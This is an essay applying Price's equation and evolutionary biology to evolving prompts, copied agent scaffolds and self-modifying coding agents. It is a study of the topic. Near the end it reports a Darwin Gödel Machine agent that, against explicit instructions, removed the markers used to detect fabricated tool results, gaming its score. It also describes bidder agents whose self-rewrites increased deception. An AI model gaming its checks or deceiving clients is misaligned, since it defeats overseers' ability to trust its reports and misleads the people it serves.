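Price's equation, ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ), separates the two influences, with selection in the first term and rewriting in the second. The proof is short:

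1. A parent with score Z and relative fitness w has offspring that average Z + ΔZ.
2. A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the next generation. The new population's average is therefore E(w(Z + ΔZ)), or E(wZ) + E(wΔZ).
3. The old average is E(Z). Because relative fitness averages 1 by definition, E(wZ) − E(Z) equals E(wZ) − E(w)E(Z), which is the covariance of w and Z.
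4. The remaining part, E(wΔZ), is another way of writing E_w(ΔZ).

Suppose a population consists of two prompts, each scored by the fraction of problems that an agent using it answers correctly. Prompt A scores 0.20 and prompt B scores 0.80, so the average is 0.50. A leaves one copy and B leaves three. Rewriting raises every copy's score by 0.05, so the next generation has one prompt at 0.25 and three at 0.85, with an average of 0.70.

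The average number of copies is two, so the relative fitness of A is 0.5 and that of B is 1.5. The covariance is (0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.8)/2 − 0.50, or 0.15. The rewriting term is (0.5 × 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.05)/2, or 0.05. Selection therefore accounts for three quarters of the rise, and changes made by the rewriting model account for the rest. The two averages alone are not enough to work out this split.

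The same calculation works for a single round of the market. A surviving agent counts as its own unchanged offspring, an agent that supplies the prompt for a replacement has one additional descendant, and a bankrupt agent has none.

In the neutral condition, every prompt has the same chance of leaving copies, so the expected covariance is zero. In any one run it will usually differ from zero, because with only 20 agents a good prompt may leave extra copies by luck. Biologists call such chance changes drift. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, removes drift from the selection term by defining fitness as an individual's expected number of offspring instead of its actual number. The change in a neutral run is therefore the rewriting bias plus drift, and averaging over ten runs reduces the drift but does not eliminate it.

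Pilgrim and colleagues did not find a statistically significant change in the neutral condition. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.039 before correcting for twelve tests and 0.117 after. But that is a large rise, and ten runs can easily miss a real effect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out some rewriting bias, and they compare each market with the neutral condition instead of relying on the market's change over time. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the token market. The token market also used significantly fewer tokens. The accuracy market used more tokens than the neutral condition, 443 against 383, but that difference could be due to chance, so they attribute three of the four differences to selection.

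At face value, this means rewriting bias supplied about half of the rise in the accuracy market, where accuracy ended 27 points above the neutral condition. In the token market, selection overcame an upward bias and took accuracy 57 points below the neutral condition. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that selection and transmission bias commonly oppose each other in biology.

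I would not trust this subtraction very far. Each run had about 50 rewritings in the neutral condition but only about 18 in the accuracy market, so bias had much less opportunity to build up there. Selection's share of the rise may therefore be well over half.

The second problem is that the bias may depend on the prompt. Suppose that rewriting pulls prompts towards the middle, so that A's copy gains 0.15 and each of B's copies loses 0.05. The average shift per parent is still +0.05, which is what a neutral run would measure. But B has three copies and A has one, so the gains and losses cancel and the weighted rewriting term is zero. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the equation with the unweighted shift, which is closer to what a neutral run estimates. This lowers the selection term in the example from 0.15 to 0.10. Both versions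 are correct, so any report of how much selection contributed has to specify which one was used.

Some critics regard the Price equation as empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win, you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a mathematical identity but thinks a good identity can reveal relationships that were hard to see before. Gardner replies that a child who has never played football needs to know exactly what Cruyff said. The equation can't predict which prompts will spread, but it shows why an experiment needs something like the neutral condition.

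### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market even though it had no effect on an agent's income there, since right and wrong answers both earned 100 units. But agents that wrote more tokens also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and similar within each condition (0.82, 0.81 and 0.78). Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*, and selection on one also changes the other.

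The reason for the correlation is fairly clear. Language models do better at multi-step arithmetic when they write out the steps, and these agents could do that only in their output. An agent with the prompt "Do not write a single word" has to produce the difference of two ten-digit products in one go and will nearly always be wrong. The correlation also appeared in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create it. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that it is a property of the model.

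If so, the same selection on the same prompts could have different side effects with a different base model. Agents with a calculator, for example, could be both brief and correct, so charging for tokens would do little harm to accuracy.

In the token market, the covariance between fitness and accuracy in Price's equation is negative, even though accuracy didn't cause any difference in reproduction. The equation therefore can't distinguish a trait that affects reproduction from one that is merely correlated with it. The experiment's payment rules make that distinction possible, but nobody has such a list of rules for a prompt that spreads online.

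The result resembles reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. But no agent here knew there was a reward. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this pair of traits because the link between them was already well known, and they expect other links to be harder to foresee. Their examples include models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and also misbehaved in unrelated ways.

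### Limits of the market experiment

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all the problems and rewrote all the prompts, so the results may reflect its particular habits. Other models may differ. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a donation game over ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. That experiment had no neutral condition, so rewriting bias could have caused the changes.

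The task was also narrow. The experimenters chose five-digit arithmetic because it has a single right answer and leaves room for performance to rise or fall. After a pilot, they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. These choices are normal for a demonstration that something can happen, but they mean the experiment provides no estimate of how often it happens elsewhere.

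The experimenters wrote the payment rules too, and people disagree about whether selection under such rules counts as natural. The token market assumes that customers pay full price for wrong answers, but customers who checked would soon stop buying from a silent calculator. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that most real systems do have token costs, and that in many areas people don't or can't check the answers. They suggest, as a next step, a market that charges for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to most businesses.

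The agents never traded, talked or undercut one another. Bankruptcy depended on an agent's own balance, regardless of what the others did, and agents competed only for places among the five potential parents. Pilgrim and colleagues call the design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

### Evolving prompts on purpose

Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms on prompts since at least 2023. The main difference from the market is that their methods have an explicit goal. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind kept a population of 50 units, each with its own task prompts, and usually ran it for 20 to 30 generations. The program paired units at random, tested their prompts on 100 training questions, and replaced the loser with an altered copy of the winner.

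Each unit also contained a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting the task prompts. The language model sometimes rewrote this instruction too, so the source of variation could evolve. The best prompt for a set of school mathematics problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9 per cent, against 80.2 per cent for a rival method's prompt, which advised the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. In a test on recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89 per cent, and a simple handwritten one scored 80 per cent.

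*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started from handwritten prompts, with some machine-written ones added for variety. In one version of the method, a prompt's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score. A language model combined two parents and altered the result. The program then pooled the old prompts with an equal number of new ones and kept the best half. On seven text-classification tasks with a small model, the evolved prompts averaged about 76 per cent and the handwritten ones 71.

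These methods show the rewriting model little or nothing about why a prompt failed. GEPA, a more recent method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gives it the details. It works as follows:

1. The program scores a simple starting prompt on a set of validation examples.
2. It chooses a parent from the pool. A prompt is eligible if it has the top score on at least one example and no other prompt dominates it, and its chance of selection grows with the number of examples on which it leads.
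3. It runs the parent on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, the tool outputs, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
4. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and revises the prompt.
5. The program tests the revision on the same batch. If it scores better than its parent, it joins the pool, and the program records its ancestry. Otherwise the program discards it.

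When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score. An optional step merges prompts from different lineages.

On six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, raised it to 48.9. GEPA averaged about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38 per cent to GEPA's 32. Merging raised the average further with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B.

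Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA's way of choosing parent prompts with two alternatives. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA's method gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. The best prompt soon became hard to improve, and prompts that were worse on average but excelled on a few examples provided other starting points. This gives a practical reason to preserve variation, which the token market lost almost completely when one lineage took over.

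Prompts can also remain useful on a model other than the one they evolved on. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to evolve prompts on Qwen3 8B, then moved them to GPT-4.1 Mini, where the prompts raised the average score by 9.0 points. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore transferred with the text, at least for these two models.

Prompts look more fragile in another of their experiments, which used GEPA to search for instructions that made a model perform worse without contradicting the task. One resulting prompt added a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, to an ordinary request to put the final answer in a certain format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it copied the format's placeholder instead of filling in its answer. Small changes to a prompt may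 usually have little effect on its fitness but sometimes reduce it sharply.

GEPA's revisions are directed variation, since the rewriting model receives the errors and revises the prompt to correct them. Much of the improvement may therefore belong in the rewriting term of Price's equation, not the selection term. Measuring this would also require the scores of the discarded revisions. The accepted ones are improvements by definition, so counting only those would overstate the effect of rewriting.

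### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

The rewriting step can produce an undesirable trait without any selection between agents. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities and costs, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based on their public statements. Another instance of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted the false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what both sides had done, considered how to win and rewrote its own instructions.

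Six models took part. When the agents had no explicit permission to deceive, they won between 2 and 10 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of their turns that contained deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. But deception was already common, as the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before the rewrite and in 90 to 98 per cent after it. It is unclear how much of the increase in contracts won was due to the increase in deception.

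Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception. Those steered towards deception did better in scenarios they had not seen before. Two of the models steered this way won every contract in those scenarios, while one of the same two won 67 per cent when steered towards honesty. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily than honesty. However, two of the models steered towards honesty made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for unsteered agents. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as greater rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it counts deceptive claims, so those agents were not good examples of honest bidding.

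The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Its experiment doesn't test this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent left more copies than another. The covariance in Price's equation is therefore zero, and the entire change is in the rewriting term. A test of stability would start with a population of mostly deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones, and replace the losers' prompts with the winners' for many rounds.

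## Copied agent scaffolds: what survives repeated rewriting

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, the agent scaffold that turns its models into a programming assistant. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update contained a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found it, and within hours people had posted copies on GitHub. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) put the total at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error. Fortune (2026) reported that a similar mistake had exposed an early version in February 2025.

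*Inside Claude Code* reports that people forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it (a fork is a copy that GitHub links to the original). WeAreDevelopers (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for a figure of 41,000. Anthropic then sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic later said the notices covered more repositories than it intended and scaled them back, so it's unclear how many copies remained.

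Forty thousand forks in a few hours is very fast reproduction, but most of the copies were presumably identical, so selection would have no differences among them to act on. Shrivastava describes in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* how Sigrid Jin used an AI tool to rebuild the core of the program in Python and published the result, "claw-code", before the next morning. It is unclear whether copyright law treats the rewrite as a copy. If it doesn't, its differences from the original were an advantage, because Anthropic could have exact copies taken down more easily.

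Claw-code presumably resembles Claude Code in its design and shares few lines with it. Similarly, the market experiment only suggested that rewritten prompts resemble their parents, but for scaffolds this resemblance has now been measured directly.

### A secret order as a marker of descent

A plagiarist could take a leaked scaffold, run it through a program that improves scaffolds automatically, and sell the result as original work. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the owner could still show where it came from. The researchers placed a mark in a scaffold and followed it through the rewriting. A mark that survives is a feature that the offspring has inherited, so the experiment also measures heredity.

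Li and colleagues' agent played ALFWorld, a text game about finding household objects and putting them somewhere. Its scaffold was a prompt template and one file of tools. The tool file had a table listing where to search for each of 61 types of object, with the most likely places first. They had estimated the table from 3,493 earlier games. For an apple, the most likely places were the fridge (a 41 per cent chance per visit), the dining table (34 per cent) and the side table (31 per cent).

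These three are nearly tied, so their order hardly matters. Li and colleagues therefore let a secret key choose the order among near-ties, and one key put the side table before the fridge. The table as a whole raised the agent's success rate from 83.6 to 88.2 per cent, while the order among ties had no measurable effect. The secret order works much like the neutral markers geneticists use to trace ancestry, which are DNA differences that don't affect survival. Anyone can read the order without seeing the file, because the agent searches rooms in the order the table gives.

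Li and colleagues ran three programs, including GEPA from the previous section, that use a language model to rewrite the scaffold based on feedback from games and a score to choose which versions to keep. They also ran the rewriting step without selection on 55 stored sets of feedback, which amounts to measuring the rewriting term of Price's equation directly.

### Five models, five levels of fidelity

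With selection off, the share of near-tied pairs that kept their order through one rewrite depended mostly on which model did the rewriting.

| Rewriting model | Order kept | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.999 | Copied the file almost word for word |
| gemma-3-27b (Google) | 0.983 | Altered about 6 of the 61 rows, mostly through copying errors |
| Qwen3.6-35B (Alibaba) | 0.93 | Left the table alone or deleted all of it |
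| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 0.59 | Dropped many rows and kept the order within the rest |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 0.002 | Wrote a few rows and a note that the others were unchanged |

These figures come from GEPA's rewriting step. The Gemma figure is for a slightly different prompt, and each model ran with its own default settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between Llama and gpt-oss is far too large to be explained by these differences in prompt and settings.

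In 153 of 157 new files, gpt-oss wrote a note like "same as original" in place of table rows. GEPA saves the reply as the new file without filling in the rows, so they are lost. The file usually still runs, but with an empty or unusable table. None of the replies reached the length limit, so the model had room to write out the rows.

When the same model only had to write a patch, listing the lines to change while a program copied everything else, it kept 96 per cent of the order. The fidelity of 0.002 therefore depends on both the model and how it saved files, and cannot be assigned to the scaffold alone, much as a virus's mutation rate depends on the machinery that copies it.

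Fidelity also depends on which feature is measured. When the table listed places by name, gemma changed the table's text in every rewrite but kept nearly all of its order. The same difficulty with single scores came up with Godfrey-Smith's five scales.

Parts of the same file can differ just as much in how well they survive. In another test, Li and colleagues added a licence notice and a small function that checks each command before the agent issues it. Gpt-oss kept the notice word for word in 89 per cent of rewrites and the check in 98 per cent, though it cut the table every time. Gpt-6-luna replaced the notice with the standard wording of the same licence in every rewrite but kept the copyright line in 93 per cent. The replacement looks like a mutation bias towards familiar text.

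Qwen3.6 seems to have a related bias against anything that looks arbitrary. Li and colleagues wrote the same table twice, once with place names and once with numbers standing for the places. Under GEPA, Qwen3.6 changed or lost the named table in 10.1 per cent of rewrites and the numbered one in 37 per cent. When it deleted a table, its stated reason was usually that the table was hard-coded or static, though this may not have been the real reason.

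In a version of the test that let the model rewrite either the prompt or the tools, a comment explaining where the numbers came from cut losses of the numbered table from 52.5 to 23.3 per cent. An unrelated comment of the same length made no detectable difference. The explanation didn't help with gpt-6-luna. Still, the result means a scaffold's text can affect how accurately a model copies it. Hintze's programs could also influence their own copying accuracy, but through settings such as the width of the network, while here the influence comes from what the text means to the copier.

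### Surviving ten edits

A small loss at each step can add up. Let *J* be the number of accepted edits between the original file and a descendant, and let *q* be the probability that one edit destroys the feature. The probability that the feature is still there at the end is

S(J) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_J)

If every edit carries the same risk and the edits are independent, this is (1 − q)^J. The next table applies the formula to Qwen3.6 over ten edits. With small patches, the model writes only the changes. Under GEPA, it returns the complete file, often with most of it unchanged. With full rewrites, it writes the whole file again. "Loss" includes any change to the table in the file, even one that would leave the secret order readable.

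| Method | Loss per edit, named table | Intact after ten | Loss per edit, numbered table | Intact after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 0.7% | 93% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Complete file under GEPA | 10.1% | 34% | 37.0% | 1% |
| Full rewrites | 45.8% | 0.2% | 78.9% | almost never |

The same model can therefore preserve the same table almost perfectly or almost certainly destroy it, depending on the editing method. People who maintain large programs mostly edit them with patches. If AI tools do the same with a scaffold the size of Claude Code, an edit will change a few files and leave the others identical. Li and colleagues could not test this because they had only one template and one tool file. They also didn't test agents that edit their own code.

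The ten-edit figures are extrapolations, since no lineage in the longest GEPA runs had more than seven accepted edits. The versions GEPA finally chose usually had one or two, because the best-scoring version tended to appear early.

The evidence also counts against the assumption that each edit carries an equal and independent risk to the named table. If it did, the share of files with the table intact would fall steadily with each edit. Among the candidates in those runs and in another set, the share was 93 per cent for files with one accepted edit, 78 per cent with two, 90 per cent with three and 91 per cent with four or more. Perhaps models tend to leave alone the kind of file that survives the first few edits. Selection may also have removed some files that had lost the table, and candidates in one run share ancestors, so a single lineage that happened to keep the table can raise the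 figure for a whole group.

Li and colleagues then ran the finished scaffolds on 134 new games and tried to detect the secret order from the agent's behaviour, counting only scaffolds whose tool file had changed at least once. They found it in 34 of the 36 scaffolds with one accepted edit and 28 of the 40 with more, or 62 of 76 overall. All six copies that gpt-oss had rewritten under GEPA had lost it, while 34 of the 35 that Qwen3.6 had rewritten under GEPA still had it. In 1,400 tests of programs that had never carried the mark, there was one false alarm. This partly solves the problem of identifying a file's parent, at least if the file's ancestor carried a marker from the start.

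The order persisted even when the researchers switched the model playing the game to gpt-oss-120b. They detected it in the same 47 of 50 GEPA copies as before, but the success rate fell from about 87 per cent to 70. The scaffold passed on its search order regardless of the base model, but its performance, and so its chance of being selected, depended heavily on the model.

### How accurate does copying have to be?

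The survival formula follows one line of descent. In a population, a useful feature can persist even if some copies lose it, as long as the files that keep it reproduce faster than the others. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be in 1971, and his condition is called the *error threshold*. Let Q be the probability that a copy keeps the feature. Let σ be the number of offspring that a file with the feature leaves for each one left by a file without it. The feature persists only if

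Q > 1/σ

When the feature is rare, an ordinary file leaves one offspring on average, while a file with the feature leaves σ, of which Qσ still have it. If Qσ is below one, the feature becomes rarer every generation, however useful it is. If Qσ is above one, the feature spreads until its share of the population reaches (Qσ − 1)/(σ − 1), where new losses balance its advantage.

Suppose a table gives a scaffold a 5 per cent advantage, so σ is 1.05. The table persists only if Q exceeds 0.952, which means that fewer than 4.8 per cent of copies lose it. Small patches lose it in 0.7 per cent of copies, and it settles in about 85 per cent of the population. GEPA loses it in 10.1 per cent of copies, so it disappears. The table would need an advantage of more than 11 per cent to persist under GEPA, and more than 85 per cent to persist through full rewrites.

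The 5 per cent is only an illustration. Li and colleagues' table raised the number of games won by about that much, but the number of copies depends on how the selecting program uses the score.

According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Eigen saw the threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. The same limit would apply to scaffolds. If a scaffold has a 5 per cent advantage only when several features are present together, and each feature has an independent 0.7 per cent chance of being lost in a copy, selection can maintain six such features but not seven. An elaborate scaffold therefore needs more accurate copying than a simple one, unless its parts are useful separately.

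The calculation assumes that a lost feature never comes back. This was almost true under GEPA, where only one of 358 attempts to rewrite a file that had already lost a table restored it. GEPA gives the rewriting model only the current version, so the model has no copy of the lost table to work from. ShinkaEvolve, which can combine material from several stored programs, restored 27 of 184 lost tables in one set of runs and 6 of 233 in another. Recombination can therefore repair some of the damage from copying, though it repaired little in these runs.

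*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* also warns that whether an error threshold exists, and where it lies, depends on the fitness landscape. Most studies assume that one sequence is best and that no mutation is lethal, but some rewrites of real scaffolds are lethal because they stop the file from running. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the error threshold, beyond which a population loses its best variant, from an extinction threshold, beyond which lethal mutations wipe out the whole population. Gpt-oss's rewrites would put a population past the error threshold for the table, since the files still work without it, whereas many of Hintze's populations died out.

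### When the test is too small

A useful feature gives an advantage only if the selection process can detect its absence. By default, GEPA compares a new file with its parent on only three games, and the new file must win more of them. If the parent wins 88 per cent of its games and the new file is equally good, the new file will still beat its parent about 23 per cent of the time by luck, assuming the games are independent. If the new file is broken, so that the agent has to work without the search tool and wins only about 76 per cent of its games, it will still beat its parent about 15 per cent of the time.

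Li and colleagues observed something close to this, with even less filtering at three games. Their counts exclude cases where the parent had won every game and so could not be beaten.

| Games per decision | Accepted, broken tool file | Accepted, working tool file | Accepted, search table lost | Accepted, search table kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 9 | 36 of 87 | 8 of 20 | 32 of 76 |
| 10 | 0 of 12 | 29 of 74 | 1 of 20 | 28 of 64 |

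Broken files passed as often as working ones at three games, but no broken files passed at ten. The numbers are small, and the result for broken files at ten games is no longer statistically significant after Li and colleagues correct for all the tests they report (p = 0.30). The result for the search table remains significant (p = 0.036).

With the three-game test, the accepted edits contained 29 losses of marked features, close to the 30.2 expected from the models' behaviour with selection switched off. Selection had almost no effect, so the covariance term in Price's equation was close to zero for these features, and rewriting determined what was inherited. With ten games, the losses were 14 per cent of the number expected without selection.

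Small tests also let through edits that don't improve anything. On new games, the 76 evolved scaffolds won only 0.8 percentage points more often than their starting scaffolds, a difference that chance could explain. The original tools were already good, which left little room for improvement, but many of the accepted edits probably passed by luck.

Selection can be added to the survival formula. If a fraction d of rewrites destroy the feature, and the test accepts those ρ times as often as the rest, the loss per accepted edit becomes

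q = ρd / (ρd + 1 − d)

For example, if 10 per cent of rewrites delete a table and the test accepts these half as often as other rewrites, the loss per accepted edit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. If the test uses three games, ρ is close to one and the loss stays near 10 per cent.

Li and colleagues recorded this formula's predictions before 96 new runs. For Qwen3.6, the formula was better than a version without selection at predicting which lineages would keep their features. It was no better than assuming that every lineage had the same chance, but that chance was calculated from the results afterwards, which gave the assumption an unfair advantage. The loss rates measured with selection off were only a rough guide to real runs.

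More games did not always mean more filtering during a run. With 30 games per decision, the test accepted deletions of the table about 0.65 times as often as rewrites that kept it, but the uncertainty range of 0.31 to 1.17 includes 1, which would mean no filtering. GEPA's final choice of a winner, which uses 40 separate games, made up for this. In the 30-game runs, 31 of the 150 candidates with at least one accepted edit had lost the table, but none of the edits leading to the winners had removed it.

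### Hitchhiking

The tool file contained another marked table, which set the order in which the agent visits numbered places of one kind, such as the first, second and third cabinet. This order had no measurable effect on success, but selection seemed to protect it. At ten games per decision, GEPA accepted only 2 of 19 rewrites that had lost it, compared with 27 of 65 that had kept it.

Rewrites that dropped one table had often damaged something else, and most of those that deleted the search table at ten games (18 of 31) had also broken the file. The test rejected the broken files, so the neutral table disappeared from the population less often. Biologists call it *hitchhiking* when a neutral variant spreads because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome, and *background selection* when a neutral variant disappears because its neighbour is harmful. Li and colleagues compare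 their result to a 1993 study of background selection by Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth.

The secret order in the search table is also a hitchhiker. It survives because the table around it is useful, and deleting the table to remove the order lowers success by about five points. In the simulated market, accuracy fell along with token use because of how the base model works, but two features of a scaffold can spread or disappear together merely because they are in the same file. A scaffold's popularity is therefore weak evidence that any particular line in it is useful.

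Sharing a file does little, however, to protect a feature that the rewriting model changes almost every time. Li and colleagues tried a second setting, in which an agent helps a customer repair a phone connection, and put a marked checklist in the tool file. The checklist had no measurable effect on success, and all 38 accepted edits to the tool file changed the checklist. Only one scaffold still carried the mark, and it had never had an accepted edit.

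## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The models in Li and colleagues' tests rewrote a scaffold that was not their own, but a coding agent can also rewrite its own scaffold, because the scaffold is an ordinary program. Any gain in programming skill should make such an agent better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on this idea. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Real AI agents can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version on a benchmark instead.

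### How the system works

The system starts with an archive that contains one coding agent. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them. The base model never changes, only the code around it. Each new agent arises as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring.
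2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually goes on to about 50 more, and the strongest agents on one of the two benchmarks face a further 140.
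5. A child that still works joins the archive whatever its score. Nothing ever leaves the archive.

The odds in the first step are proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor is about 0.05 for an agent that solves 20 per cent of its tasks and 0.5 for one that solves 50 per cent. The second factor shrinks with every working child. An agent that solves 50 per cent and has nine such children is about as likely to become a parent as an agent that solves 20 per cent and has none. This makes it hard for one lineage to take over, as happened in the token market.

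### Scores, cost and comparison runs

Zhang and colleagues had the system generate 80 new agents on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini as their base model. The best score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some gap is normal when a program picks the best of many agents on a small sample, because the winner's score is partly due to luck.

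The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source, human-designed agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked.

Three further versions of the system each lacked one of its parts.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
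| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row best separates the effect of selection from that of rewriting, and it shows that directed edits achieved little until the program also selected among the results. Without an archive, the program discards broken children but otherwise builds on the latest version, good or bad. The edits were still directed, since a model read the failures and proposed a remedy each time, but 80 of them in a row gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

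Self-modification mattered less. When the starting agent did all the editing, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost less to run, at about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The ten-point gap is probably real on Polyglot but less certain on SWE-bench.

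The variant that always edits the best agent copies the method of *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). In that paper's experiments, gains from changing only the scaffold seemed to reach a limit. In the full system, the line of descent leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent. A rule that always edits the best agent would have abandoned that line.

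Self-modification also made reproduction succeed more often. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent did all the editing. One likely reason is the editing tool. The starting agent's tool could only overwrite a whole file, much like the full rewrites that destroyed so many of Li and colleagues' tables. Agent 24, the ancestor of many later agents, had a tool that could replace an exact piece of text without changing the rest of the file. Hintze's programs also evolved more accurate copying, but through two chance deletions, whereas here a model suggested the change while trying to make the agent better at fixing bugs.

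### Does the improvement belong to the scaffold?

Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved scaffolds to other base models without further changes.

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
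| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. That holds for SWE-bench, where the scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the model it evolved on, but almost none of the improvement carried over on Polyglot. There, the starting scaffold on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0 per cent) beat the evolved scaffold on o3-mini (30.7 per cent), so changing the base model raised the score slightly more than the whole evolutionary run did. Perhaps the evolved scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

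The scaffolds carried over to the other benchmark to some extent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected agents for using their tools and not making up the results, rather than for coding skill. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out results for a tool it hadn't run, such as a list of passed tests. The researchers had the scaffold record special markers whenever a tool ran, and treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign that it had made up a result. Agents scored up to 2 for using their tools and avoiding such inventions.

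Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, because the second edit, against explicit instructions, removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. The model could still invent results, but the program could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

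The Darwin Gödel Machine researchers found no sign of cheating in the main runs, although o1 saw SWE-bench's private tests when it suggested improvements. They checked the code by hand and cite the transfer of the gains to other models and tasks as further evidence. This evidence is less convincing for Polyglot than for SWE-bench, because the gains on Polyglot transferred only weakly between models.

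### The successors of 2026

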